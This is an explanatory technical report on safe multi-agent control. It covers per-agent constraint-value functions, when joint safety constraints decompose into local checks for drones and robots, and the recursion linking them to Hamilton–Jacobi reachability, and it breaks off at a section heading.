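# Per-agent constraint-value functions and decentralised safety checks in multi-agent control

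## The problem: a team that must stay safe when each member sees only part of the scene

Multi-agent safe control is the study of how to steer a team of robots, vehicles or other automated agents towards a common goal while keeping each one within limits, such as a minimum distance from its neighbours. It draws on control theory and, increasingly, on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error. Safety is harder to ensure for a team than for a single machine because the team is safe only if no member ever breaks its limits, but each member usually has to act on information it can sense or receive nearby. One approach is to split the team's safety into per-agent constraint-value functions, each of which predicts the worst future breach of one agent's limits.

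### Three drones and a corridor

Three small drones start on one side of a narrow corridor and must reach three goals on the other side. Nobody tells the drones which goal to take or who goes first. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) includes this task, both with real drones and in simulation on a flat square with sides of length 1. In the simulation, each drone is a disc of radius 0.05, and the corridor is less than four drone radii wide, so two drones cannot go through side by side.

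Each drone's position and velocity take four numbers, which makes twelve for the team. Together with the fixed walls and goals, these numbers form the joint state x. Every 0.03 seconds, each drone i picks an acceleration u_i. The dynamics f map the joint state and all three accelerations to the next joint state: x^{k+1} = f(x^k, u^k), where k is the time step.

Each drone i has only its local observation o_i = O_i(x), which contains its own position and velocity and those of anything within a distance of 0.5. Its decision rule π_i turns o_i into an acceleration, and the joint policy π consists of all the drones' rules.

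The drones share one team cost, l(x, u). For each goal, it adds the distance to the nearest drone, a small fixed penalty if no drone has quite reached the goal, and a small penalty for flying effort. If a drone sits on one goal while blocking the other drones, the team cost stays high because the distances to the remaining goals still count.

Safety enters through a constraint function h_i for each drone. For collisions between drones it is 0.10, the distance at which two discs touch, minus the distance to the nearest neighbour's centre. If that neighbour is 0.12 away, h_i = −0.02 and all is well; at 0.08, h_i = +0.02 and the discs overlap. A similar term covers the walls, and h_i is the larger of the two. (Zhang and colleagues also add a jump of 0.5 on either side of zero, which leaves some room for errors in the learned predictions. The examples here leave it out.)

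Throughout this report, a positive value means that a limit is violated, and a value of zero or below means that it holds. Some papers use the opposite sign, such as *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026), where the robustness score is above zero when a rule holds. Formulas from such papers appear here with the sign flipped.

With these pieces in place, the multi-agent safe optimal control problem is to choose the decision rules π_1, …, π_N of N agents so as to

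minimise Σ_{k≥0} l(x^k, π(x^k))

subject to h_i(O_i(x^k)) ≤ 0 for every agent i and every step k ≥ 0,

where the joint state follows the dynamics from a safe starting point. If h(x) stands for the joint violation, the largest of the h_i at one step, the constraint shrinks to h(x^k) ≤ 0 at every step.

A constraint function describes only the present. Two drones that are 0.12 apart and closing at full speed satisfy h_i ≤ 0 but are about to crash, because neither can brake in the 0.02 that remains. In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) impose the same kind of every-step constraint on each agent's observation. They handle this problem by adding a braking margin to the required distance, which grows with the square of the closing speed. That works when the designer knows how the agents brake. Otherwise the violation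 has to be forecast, which is what a constraint-value function does.

### Safe at every step, or safe on average

Much of the work on safe reinforcement learning solves a different problem. Its standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which an agent collects rewards and incurs costs, and the expected total cost must stay within a budget. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) compares this constraint with one that applies at every step. If C_t is the cost of step t, the CMDP requires E[Σ_t γ^t C_t] ≤ d, where E is the average over possible runs, γ is a discount factor below one and d is the budget. The every-step version requires C_t ≤ w for each step, where w is the limit for a single step. Besides collision avoidance, the paper gives the example of a robot holding a glass, which may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface.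 A robot that sometimes dropped the glass could still satisfy the constraint on average cost.

A short trajectory shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose two of the drones fly past each other in opposite directions at full speed, on parallel lines only 0.09 apart. Ten steps of this take about a third of a second:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
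| Distance between centres | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| h_i for both drones | −0.16 | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.01 | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.16 | −0.21 |

The drones collide at step 5, but the average of h_i over the ten steps is −0.084 because the negative values at the safe steps outweigh the positive value at the collision. CMDPs normally prevent this cancellation by using costs that are never negative, such as 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for a safe one. But a simulated run lasts 128 steps, so one unsafe step gives an average cost of about 0.008. A policy that produces this collision on every run would therefore meet a limit of 0.01 on the average cost per step, which is one of the forms of constraint listed in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022). The every-step constraint rules the policy out because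 it depends only on the largest value of h_i, which is +0.01.

The budgets used in practice are often far looser than that. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, give 25 as a typical budget in Safety Gymnasium, a common suite of test tasks. If each unsafe step counts as 1 and there is no discounting, a policy can spend 25 steps of every run in collision and still stay within the budget. Wagner and colleagues accept such budgets for wear and tear or battery use, where a small amount is acceptable, but object to using them for crashes.

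Small budgets do limit how often strict safety is violated. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that the probability of at least one unsafe step in a run never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps. An undiscounted budget of 0.01 unsafe steps per run therefore keeps the share of runs with any collision to 1% or less. A budget of 25 sets no such limit, since a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

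In principle, setting the budget to zero enforces strict safety in a CMDP, as Wagner and colleagues observe. Costs cannot be negative, so an expected total of zero means that violations have probability zero. But Zhang and colleagues report that the usual training methods, which weigh cost against reward with an adjustable multiplier, become unstable at a budget of zero.

The team versions of the CMDP inherit all this. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) sets a separate limit on each agent's expected discounted cost. Zheng and colleagues use a single cost for the team. They define the cost of a run as its worst violation, whenever it occurs, but they limit only the average of this cost over runs. A violation can therefore no longer be averaged away within a run, though a few bad flights can still be offset by many good ones.

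### Training together and acting apart

The obvious way to find good decision rules is to treat the team as one large agent, with a central controller that reads x and picks everyone's action, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the team. If each drone chose among just five accelerations, three drones would have 125 joint actions, seven would have 78,125, and twenty would have about 95 trillion. Some central computations grow more slowly but are still demanding. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) gives timings for a central safety filter, a component that changes the agents' proposed actions as little as possible to prevent collisions. The number of constraints in this filter grows only with the square of the team size. For 20 agents, the filter takes 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time available for each control step, compared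 with 0.6 milliseconds per agent for a local policy. The filter also needs every agent's state and proposed action at every step.

At the other extreme, each drone could learn by itself and treat the others as part of the environment, which then keeps changing as they learn. Suppose drone A learns to wait at the corridor because B always rushes in, but B, after a few collisions, learns to wait for A. What A learned was correct at the time but is now wrong, and both drones hover at the entrance. *Delay-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative and Competitive Environments* (2020) explains that, to a separate learner, the environment no longer has the Markov property (the next state depends only on the present state and the learner's own action), which most reinforcement learning algorithms need to converge.

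Zhang and colleagues' flights with real drones give some evidence of both problems, though they don't test either cleanly. They compared their learning method, Def-MARL, with central and decentralised versions of model predictive control, which uses a model of the dynamics to plan a short way ahead and replans at every step. Each method flew the corridor from 16 random starting positions. The central planner never succeeded, because it sent the drone closest to the goals and left the others behind. When the experimenters assigned a goal to each drone, it succeeded in 87.5% of flights. The numerical optimiser seems to have been stuck in a poor solution, so the original failures are weak evidence against central control as such. The decentralised planner, also with assigned goals, succeeded in 62.5% of flights. Each drone assumed that the others would keep their current velocity, and when they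 did not, drones entered each other's safety radius, though none crashed because the radius is larger than the drone. These failures are more relevant, since they came from wrong predictions about teammates. Def-MARL succeeded in all 16 flights.

Def-MARL uses a compromise called centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the dominant approach to cooperative multi-agent learning. During training, usually in a simulator, the learning program may use any available information, including the joint state, every agent's actions and the other agents' decision rules. After training, each agent acts only on its own information. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) says that CTDE has never been formally defined, and counts as CTDE any method that trains with information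 the agents will not have in operation. According to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), CTDE and fully central control may use identical mechanisms, but differ in whether central information is still accessible after training.

In many of these methods the central part is a critic, a learned function that estimates how well things will go from a given situation. Its inputs are the joint state, or all the observations, and often all the drones' actions as well. Given the joint state and all the actions, the next state doesn't depend on what the other drones have learned, so the transitions the critic learns from stay consistent as the drones' decision rules change. Later states still depend on those rules, but the training program has access to them and can use them. The critic's estimates guide the training of the actors, the decision rules that take only local observations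 as input. After training, the engineers discard the critic and load the actors onto the drones.

Amato traces this idea to the theory of team decisions in the 1950s and 1960s, in which a solution is worked out for the whole team and each member is given its part. It reappeared around 2002 in planning for decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, or Dec-POMDPs. In a Dec-POMDP, the agents share one reward, and each must act on the history of its own observations, even though their policies are planned centrally. Finding the best joint policy for a finite problem takes essentially doubly exponential time in the worst case, whereas a single agent that sees everything can solve its problem in polynomial time.

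Two algorithms then brought the scheme into deep reinforcement learning. Ryan Lowe and colleagues introduced MADDPG in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017). MADDPG gives each agent a critic trained on all the agents' actions and an actor trained only on that agent's own observation. COMA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, uses one central critic to work out how much each agent contributed to the team's result. It compares the value of the action an agent took with the average value of the actions it might have taken, holding the other agents' actions fixed.

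CTDE moves much of the burden of a large team into training, but team size still matters there. Zhang and colleagues ran out of graphics memory when they tried to go beyond 16 agents. CTDE also doesn't give agents the information they lack in operation. The problem as stated above lets π_i depend only on the current observation, and Amato warns that such rules can be arbitrarily worse than rules with a memory. For example, a drone without memory cannot take account of a neighbour that it saw go behind a pillar a second ago.

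A critic that needs the joint state is useless on a drone that does not have it, so it can be discarded after training. Def-MARL keeps its predictions of each drone i's own worst violation and uses them in flight, because they take only that drone's observation o_i as input.

### Decentralised and distributed execution

Papers use "decentralised" for two different arrangements. In strictly decentralised execution, the agents exchange no messages while they operate, whereas in distributed execution they may exchange messages with their neighbours. Amato's CTDE methods use strictly decentralised execution. In *Communication-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Cooperative UAV Deployment* (2026), the drones exchange several rounds of messages before each action, so execution is distributed despite the title. Zhang and colleagues call their policies distributed and note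 that others would say "decentralised". Their o_i can include messages from neighbours and information relayed from the neighbours' own neighbours.

A drone can measure the distance to its neighbour with a camera or receive the neighbour's position by radio. Its action is π_i(o_i) in both cases, but the two methods can fail in different ways because the camera depends on line of sight and the radio depends on the link. If the link drops, o_i changes even though nothing in the corridor has moved, and any safety prediction based on o_i may change too. Zhang and colleagues leave sensor noise and communication delays out of their model, so their theoretical results apply to a team whose messages arrive intact and on time.

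## Which joint constraints can be written as a maximum of local ones

Consider the three drones at a single time step. Drone i is safe when h_i(o_i) ≤ 0, and S_i is the set of joint states in which that holds. The team is safe when the joint state lies in S_1, S_2 and S_3 at once, so the joint safe set S is the intersection of the three. Several numbers are all zero or below exactly when the largest of them is, so for N agents

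S = S_1 ∩ S_2 ∩ … ∩ S_N = {x : max_i h_i(O_i(x)) ≤ 0}.

Each drone checks its own h_i and raises an alarm if the value is positive. The team is safe if no drone raises an alarm, so the joint check is a logical AND of the local checks and doesn't require computing the maximum.

Computer scientists use the same rule to check the state of a network. *Survey of Distributed Decision* (Feuilloley and Fraigniaud, 2016) explains that each processor accepts or rejects what it can see, and the whole state counts as legal only if every processor accepts. This makes some properties easy to check and their opposites hard. To confirm that no two neighbours have the same colour, each processor only has to look at its own neighbours. Confirming that some pair of neighbours does share a colour is harder because every processor would have to accept, including those far from the pair, so information about the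 pair has to reach them.

The sign of the maximum shows whether the team is safe, but its size depends on the units. Suppose drone 1 is 0.02 metres too close to a neighbour and drone 2's battery is 1°C too hot. The maximum is then 1, from drone 2. If distance is measured in millimetres, drone 1's violation becomes 20 and is the maximum instead. Multiplying any h_i by a positive constant leaves the safe set unchanged, but it can change which agent has the maximum, and therefore which agent's violation a training method reduces when it lowers the maximum. One remedy is to divide the violations by amounts that the designer considers equally serious, such as 0.05 metres and 5°C, which gives 0.4 and 0.2 here. The problem doesn't arise in the drone tasks of Zhang and colleagues, where every constraint is a distance.

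### The exact condition

A joint safe set can be written as a maximum of local constraint functions if and only if it is an intersection of sets S_i such that agent i can tell from o_i alone whether the joint state is in S_i. To construct the functions from such sets, let h_i be −1 for observations from states in S_i and +1 for all others. Conversely, the definition above gives the sets from the functions.

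Such sets exist exactly when, in every unsafe joint state, at least one agent has an observation that never occurs in a safe state. If this condition holds, each agent can reject exactly the observations that never occur in a safe state. Every unsafe state then causes an alarm, and no safe state does. If the condition fails, there is an unsafe state in which every agent's observation also occurs in some safe state. Each agent has to accept its observation to avoid a false alarm in that safe state, so the team accepts the unsafe state.

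The rule that a network may have at most one leader, which appears in *Local Distributed Decision* (2010), is a standard example of a constraint that cannot be written this way. Suppose two drones that are out of contact both act as leader. Each sees only itself as leader, just as it would if there were no other. Randomness helps only a little. Feuilloley and Fraigniaud describe a check in which each leader accepts with probability p. The check then accepts a single leader with probability p and detects two with probability 1 − p². At p = 0.618, it is right 61.8% of the time whether there is one leader or two, which is far too unreliable for a safety check.

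### A shared power budget

Two robots share a supply of 1 kilowatt, and each measures only its own draw, e_1 or e_2. The joint constraint is e_1 + e_2 ≤ 1. Suppose it could be written as max(h_1(e_1), h_2(e_2)) ≤ 0 for some functions h_1 and h_2. The draws (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both safe, so h_1(1) ≤ 0 and h_2(1) ≤ 0. Then max(h_1(1), h_2(1)) ≤ 0, so the robots would also accept the draws (1, 1), which total twice the supply. Therefore no pair of local functions can reproduce this constraint, however much data they are trained on.

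On a graph with e_1 and e_2 as its axes, the safe draws form a triangle. Separate checks accept every combination of an acceptable e_1 with an acceptable e_2, so the accepted draws form a rectangle (possibly with gaps). The largest rectangle that fits inside the triangle has half its area and limits each robot to half the supply. For N robots, an equal split covers N!/N^N of the safe region, which is 22% for three robots and about 0.04% for ten.

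Suppose three robots share 10 kilowatts and draw 6, 2 and 1. The total is 9, so the team is safe with 1 kilowatt to spare. An equal split allows each robot 3.33, which gives violations of +2.67, −1.33 and −2.33. The maximum is positive, so the first robot raises an alarm. With a split of 7, 2 and 1, these draws would pass, but draws of 2, 6 and 1 would fail despite having the same total. A fixed split catches every overload, but it also causes false alarms, which become more common as the team grows.

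The robots can avoid the false alarms by trading their allowances. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Constraint-coupled Resource Allocation*, rewrite a shared budget as one constraint per agent. For the robots it becomes

e_i ≤ d_i + Σ_j w_ij (y_j − y_i),

where d_i is robot i's initial share, the sum runs over its neighbours, the y's are numbers that neighbours exchange, and w_ij is a weight for each link. Each term in the sum is a transfer of allowance along a link. Suppose robot 3 passes 2 kilowatts of allowance to robot 2, which passes 3 to robot 1. The allowances become 6.33, 2.33 and 1.33, and all three robots accept their draws. Every transfer adds to one allowance what it takes from another, so the total stays at 10. Wu and colleagues prove that the new problem is equivalent to the original one if the communication network is connected. It makes no difference how the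 designer divides the budget at the start.

This doesn't contradict the proof for two robots, which assumed that each robot knows only its own draw. Here each robot also knows its current allowance, which it needs messages to update. Starting from a safe allocation, Wu and colleagues' algorithm stays within the budget at every round of messages. If a disturbance puts the allocation over budget, the algorithm brings it back within a set number of rounds. To do so, it holds back a small reserve. If the reserve is fixed, the final allocation is slightly worse than the best one.

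*Distributed Safety Critical Control among Uncontrollable Agents Using Reconstructed Control Barrier Functions* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that not every joint constraint can be split by addition. Splitting also requires every agent to keep to its part, which a designer can't ensure if one of them is a pedestrian. In the paper's method, each robot estimates the states of the others and checks its own copy of the joint constraint, with a correction that makes passing this check sufficient to guarantee the joint constraint. But the method assumes that every controlled robot has the current value of the joint constraint function. A distance sensor can supply this value for two robots that must keep apart. For the power budget, the robots would have to know the total draw, and then they wouldn't need a split.

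### Collisions

Collision avoidance can be written as a maximum of local constraints because a drone can detect any neighbour that it might be touching. If two drones overlap, both of their constraint functions are positive. This duplication does not affect the maximum, although a sum would count the collision twice. It also helps if one drone fails to detect the other, because the second drone's function can still register the collision.

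One check per pair is enough in principle. Guo and colleagues prove safety for the whole team from the fact that at least one agent enforces each pair's constraint. *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (2026) assigns each pair to one agent. The penalty for an assignment is the smallest change to that agent's action that would enforce the constraint, and it is infinite if the agent can't make the change. The other agent doesn't have to enforce the constraint, but it also isn't there as a backup if the assigned agent fails. In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), both vehicles keep a mirrored version of the constraint and share the effort of avoidance. Any shares that add up to one are safe, and they affect only how far each vehicle may depart from its backup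 plan. The proof requires both vehicles to compute the constraint from the same broadcast states.

The decomposition can still fail if agents ignore some of their neighbours. In Guo and colleagues' method, each agent checks only a fixed number of its nearest neighbours and obstacles. For identical drones and a fixed minimum distance, checking only the nearest neighbour would be enough, because if it is far enough away then so are all the others. But the required distance in their method grows with closing speed, so a fast drone can be too close even when all the nearer ones are far enough away. If both drones leave each other off their lists, neither checks the pair. Guo and colleagues attribute the violations that remain in their simulations, which affect fewer than 2% of agents, to these shortened lists, limited observation and discrete time steps.

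### Staying connected

A team that relays messages may also have to stay connected, so that every robot can reach every other through some chain of links. Suppose four drones have split into two pairs that are out of range of each other, which makes the team unsafe. Each drone sees exactly one neighbour, as it would at the end of an unbroken chain of four. Every drone's observation therefore also occurs in a safe state, so checks that use only a drone's immediate surroundings can't detect the split.

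One of Zhang and colleagues' simulated tasks, CONNECTSPREAD, has a connectivity constraint of this local kind. Three drones must cover goals on the far side of a large obstacle without losing contact. The constraint takes each drone's distance to its nearest teammate, subtracts 0.45 (a little less than the communication range of 0.5) and uses the largest result in the team. Zhang and colleagues state that it is valid only for three drones or fewer. A team of three can only split by leaving a drone alone, but four drones can split into two pairs, where each drone still has a teammate nearby and satisfies the constraint. With three drones, Def-MARL did well on the task, and on average 97.9% of drones stayed within all their limits for the whole run.

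For larger teams, Zhang and colleagues suggest using an eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with each robot's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for each link. A graph is connected if and only if the second-smallest eigenvalue is positive (Geurts, Saccani and colleagues, 2026, *Distributed Model Predictive Control with Connectivity-based Contracts*). That eigenvalue is 0.59 for a chain of four robots (the eigenvalues are 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41) and 0 for two separate pairs (0, 0, 2 and 2). Zhang and colleagues' text has "second-largest", which would give 2 in both cases. The second-smallest eigenvalue depends on every link in the team, so no robot can compute it from its own links.

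Drones can detect a split by relaying information over several hops, because a drone that knows the size of the team can count how many others it can reach. This relaying takes time. Feuilloley and Fraigniaud report that when messages are short, checking various forms of connectivity takes on the order of √n + D rounds of messages, where n is the number of processors and D is the largest number of hops between any two.

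Labels can make the check much faster. In an example from Feuilloley and Fraigniaud, processors can't tell locally whether their network contains a loop, but they can verify in one round that it doesn't if each one is labelled with its distance from a chosen root. Similar labels work for connectivity if the team agrees in advance that only drone 1 may have the label 0. Every other drone checks that it has a neighbour whose label is lower by one. In a group cut off from drone 1, the drone with the lowest label has no such neighbour, so it raises an alarm. Out-of-date labels can cause false alarms, but a split team fails the check whatever its labels are.

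Geurts and colleagues replace the eigenvalue condition with a stricter one that does decompose. The robots choose a set of links that connects the whole team, usually a spanning tree, which has no spare links. For each link, both robots agree to stay inside a disc centred midway between their planned positions, with a diameter equal to the communication range, so they are always within range of each other. Each robot's "contract" is the overlap of the discs for its own links, and the team stays connected if every robot stays within its contract. The contracts rule out some harmless moves, such as two robots leaving their disc side by side.

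This extra strictness made the problem much easier to solve. Geurts and colleagues simulated seven small cars in 31 combinations of starting points and targets. The team split in all 31 runs without connectivity contracts and in none with them. Imposing the eigenvalue condition directly also kept the team connected, but the median solution took 219 milliseconds, and a new control action was due every 40 milliseconds. With the contracts, the median was 2.3 milliseconds. Limiting the eigenvalue solver to one iteration per step cut its median to 19 milliseconds, but the team split in 4 runs and cars came too close in 6.

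### Covering a target together

Some team requirements are met as long as one agent does its part. In another of Zhang and colleagues' flight tasks, INSPECT, two drones must keep a moving target in view between them, and each takes over when the target is on its side. Let g_i ≤ 0 when drone i can see the target. The team succeeds if g_1 ≤ 0 or g_2 ≤ 0, which is the same as min(g_1, g_2) ≤ 0. Either drone may lose sight of the target while the other watches it. If neither has information about what the other sees, each drone's local check must allow it to have no view, so both checks still pass when both drones have lost the target. If each drone tells the other whether it can see the target, both can check the team requirement locally.

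The corridor task has a similar requirement, since every goal needs a drone but it doesn't matter which one. Assigning each drone a goal would make the requirement local, but it would forbid every other assignment. Zhang and colleagues instead put goal coverage in the team cost, which doesn't have to be split between the drones.

### Adding violations instead

The drones could also add up their violations rather than take the largest. If the h_i can be negative, a sum has the same flaw as an average over time, since one drone's safety margin can cancel another's collision. *Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (Ohnemus, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using functions that are zero inside an agent's safe set and positive outside it. The sum of such functions is zero exactly when their maximum is zero, so both give the same joint safe set. The sum and the maximum differ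 in how they let a team recover once an agent is outside its safe set.

Recovery sometimes requires a safe agent to give up its safety for a while. If a car comes up too fast behind a line of others, the last car in the line may have to speed up and get too close to the car in front of it. A rule that each agent's violation must never rise would forbid this. Ohnemus and colleagues' structured control barrier functions allow it. A barrier function is a function of the state that some action can always keep at or below zero, and in their version some action can also bring it back down when it is positive. Each agent i has a function h_i(x_i) of its own state, defined up to some limit γ, and the set of functions must meet three conditions:

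1. Whatever the states of agent i and its neighbours (within the limit γ), agent i has an action for which h_i changes by at most −Δ_i + β_i. The required decrease Δ_i is positive whenever agent i is outside its safe set. The allowance β_i depends on the states of agent i and its neighbours.
2. If agent i and all its neighbours are in their safe sets, agent i has an action that keeps h_i at zero.
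3. The allowances β_i of all the agents never add up to more than zero.

A positive β_i can let agent i's violation rise, but other agents must then have negative allowances and improve by more than their own Δ_i. Ohnemus and colleagues prove that under these conditions the sum h(x) = Σ_i h_i(x_i) is a barrier function for the whole team if it starts at or below γ. When the first condition is summed over all agents, the allowances contribute at most zero, so h(x) falls by at least Σ_i Δ_i, which is positive as long as any agent is outside its safe set. Since no h_i is negative, a total of at most γ also keeps each h_i at or below γ, so the conditions apply again at the next step. Once all agents are safe, the second condition keeps them safe.

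A rule that the maximum must fall would also let a safe agent's violation rise, but it permits different recoveries. Suppose two agents have the following violations before and after a step:

| Violations before → after | Maximum | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) → (1, 2) | falls from 4 to 2 | falls from 4 to 3 |
| (0, 4) → (3, 3) | falls from 4 to 3 | rises from 4 to 6 |
| (4, 3) → (5, 1) | rises from 4 to 5 | falls from 7 to 6 |

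If the maximum violation has to fall, no agent's violation can exceed the largest initial one, but violations may spread to the whole team. Requiring the sum to fall keeps the total from growing, but the largest violation may still grow. The sum is therefore a poor choice if one deep violation does more harm than several shallow ones, as it would in a crash. To address this, Ohnemus and colleagues let each agent set a separate limit on its own temporary violations.

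Planning can widen the range of states from which a team can recover. At each step, the agents search for the sequence of actions that needs the smallest total relaxation of their limits, with a heavy weight on violations at the end of the plan, as measured by the structured functions. If the weight is large enough, the minimum total is a barrier function with a larger safe set than the original sum. A safety filter then keeps the agents' actions within the relaxed limits.

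Ohnemus and colleagues tested this on a line of miniature race cars that had to keep gaps of 0.8 to 1.4 metres and speeds of 0.1 to 0.9 metres per second. The cars' own controllers deliberately aimed for 1.5. One car approached the line from behind at high speed and joined it shortly before it would have crashed. Later the leading car dropped out and rejoined at the back in the same way. Both times some gaps and speeds went outside their limits for a while and then recovered. The experiment shows that the method can recover from a hard case, but not that a distributed version works on real cars, because a central program did the computing. They also argue that existing predictive methods would have failed and that the cars would probably have crashed under their own controllers, but they report no comparison runs on the track.

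The sum doesn't handle the shared power budget either, since the team's safe set is still just the combination of the agents' own safe sets. The cars' minimum gap fits this form only because the gap to the car in front counts as part of the following car's own state. Ohnemus and colleagues leave constraints that link several agents' states to future work. Yet their own method has a shared budget, because before a car joins or leaves, the team has to check that the violations at the end of the plan add up to no more than γ. No car can do that alone, so they suggest either passing messages to compute the total or giving each car an equal share of γ. With four cars and γ = 1, each share is 0.25, so the team would reject a newcomer if one car's violation were 0.4 and the others' were zero, even though the total is well within the limit.

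## The per-agent constraint-value function over time

The joint violation describes a single time step, so the team also needs a forecast of the worst violation ahead. This forecast splits between the agents in the same way if their decision rules are fixed and the dynamics are deterministic.

Under those conditions, the joint state x^τ at step τ settles the rest of the flight, because π gives the actions and f gives the state that follows. Zhang and colleagues define the constraint-value function as the largest joint violation from that step onward:

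V^h(x^τ; π) = max_{k≥τ} h(x^k).

The per-agent constraint-value function does the same for drone i's own constraint:

V_i^h(x^τ; π) = max_{k≥τ} h_i(O_i(x^k)).

If V_i^h is zero or below, drone i's constraint holds at every future step, and the absolute value of V_i^h is the smallest margin the drone will have. For example, a value of −0.03 means that drone i will always stay at least 0.03 clear of a collision. Zhang and colleagues write V_i^h as a function of o_i alone, which assumes that drone i's observation contains enough information to forecast its own future. This report writes it as a function of the joint state, which always contains enough information.

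### Exchanging the two maxima

The max-decomposition takes four lines:

V^h(x^τ; π) = max_{k≥τ} h(x^k)

= max_{k≥τ} max_i h_i(O_i(x^k))

= max_i max_{k≥τ} h_i(O_i(x^k))

= max_i V_i^h(x^τ; π).

The first and last lines are the definitions of V^h and V_i^h, and the second uses the definition of the joint violation. The third line exchanges the two maxima. To see why this is allowed, put the violations in a table with a row for each drone and a column for each step. One can find the largest entry by taking the maximum of each column and then the largest of those, or by starting with the rows. In this example, drone A clips a wall at step 2 while B stays clear of everything, and nothing gets worse after step 3:

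| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Largest in the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h_A | −0.10 | −0.04 | +0.02 | −0.06 | V_A^h = +0.02 |
| h_B | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.05 | −0.03 | V_B^h = −0.03 |
| Joint violation h | −0.08 | −0.04 | +0.02 | −0.03 | V^h = +0.02 |

The identity holds for every starting step. From step 3 onward, A's collision is in the past, so V_A^h is −0.06, V_B^h is still −0.03, and V^h is −0.03.

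The exchange works because both operations are maxima. It fails for requirements that only one agent has to meet at a time, such as keeping a target in view. Suppose two drones take turns watching the target, so that g_1 is −1 and then +1 while g_2 is +1 and then −1. The smaller value is −1 at both steps, so the team never loses the target. But each drone loses it at one step, so the largest g_i over time is +1 for both drones, and the smaller of these maxima is also +1. Per-agent forecasts would therefore wrongly predict that the team loses the target.

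### Each forecast depends on the whole team

V_i^h covers only drone i's constraint, but its value depends on every drone's decision rule. Suppose drone A hovers in open space, and B flies straight at it from 0.30 away at a speed of 0.4. Zhang and colleagues' simulation limits acceleration to 1, so B needs a distance of 0.08 to stop. If B's rule is to brake at once, B stops 0.22 from A, and V_A^h is −0.12. If B's rule is to brake only when it is 0.15 from A, B stops 0.07 from A, the discs overlap, and V_A^h is +0.03. A's state and decision rule are the same in both cases.

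The max-decomposition therefore evaluates a given joint policy, and it holds whether that policy is good or bad. It doesn't split the choice of a policy into separate problems, because a change that lowers one drone's value may raise another's.

It also means that a change to any drone's rule can make every drone's function out of date. This happens constantly during training, when the rules and functions change together. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) face the same problem in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, with a single agent that must cope with an adversarial disturbance. They learn the policy's safety value alongside a second value that determines the policy. A tiny change in the second value can switch the agent to a different action and make the safety value jump, so they update the safety value in larger steps to keep up with the policy.

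### The recursion

The largest violation from now on is either the present one or the largest from the next step on. Splitting off the first step in the definition gives

V_i^h(x^k; π) = max{h_i(O_i(x^k)), V_i^h(x^{k+1}; π)}.

In the table, this means filling in A's values from right to left. The value at step 3 is −0.06. At step 2 it is the larger of +0.02 and −0.06, which is +0.02, and it stays at +0.02 for steps 1 and 0. The joint function V^h satisfies the same recursion, with h in place of h_i.

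V_i^h therefore never rises during a flight, so a drone that starts with a value at or below zero keeps a value at or below zero. If the value computed on board rises, either the learned function is inaccurate or an assumption no longer holds, for example because a teammate has stopped following its rule.

The recursion comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the study of which states a controller can keep out of a failure set. For the drones, the failure set contains every joint state with h(x) > 0. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, trace the theory to differential games, in which one player steers the system and the other disturbs it. For an avoidance task, they score each trajectory by its smallest safety margin. With the sign flipped, that is its largest violation. They then work out the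 score when both players do as well as they can, and its sign shows whether the controller can avoid failure from a given state. Without a disturbance, the corresponding recursion is

V*(x) = max{h(x), min_u V*(f(x, u))},

where u is the joint action of the team. V^h has no minimum in its recursion because the policy has already chosen the action.

A drone flying toward a long wall shows the difference between the two functions. Speed in Zhang and colleagues' simulation is also limited to 1, and a drone at full speed needs a distance of 0.5 to stop. If it is 0.3 from the wall, h_i is −0.3, which satisfies the constraint, but no decision rule can prevent the crash, so V* is positive. If it is 0.6 from the wall, the outcome depends on the rule. A drone that brakes at once stops with 0.1 to spare, so its V_i^h is −0.1. One that waits 0.2 seconds has only 0.4 left when it starts braking, so it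 crashes. Rao and colleagues note that the states from which a particular policy stays safe are always a subset of those from which some policy could.

The traditional way to compute V* is to solve a differential equation on a grid of states, which takes memory and computing time that grow exponentially with the number of state variables. The joint state of three drones has twelve variables, so a grid with 50 points per variable would have about 2.4 × 10^20 points. Def-MARL and similar methods therefore learn the functions from simulated flights.

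### Why learning needs a discount factor

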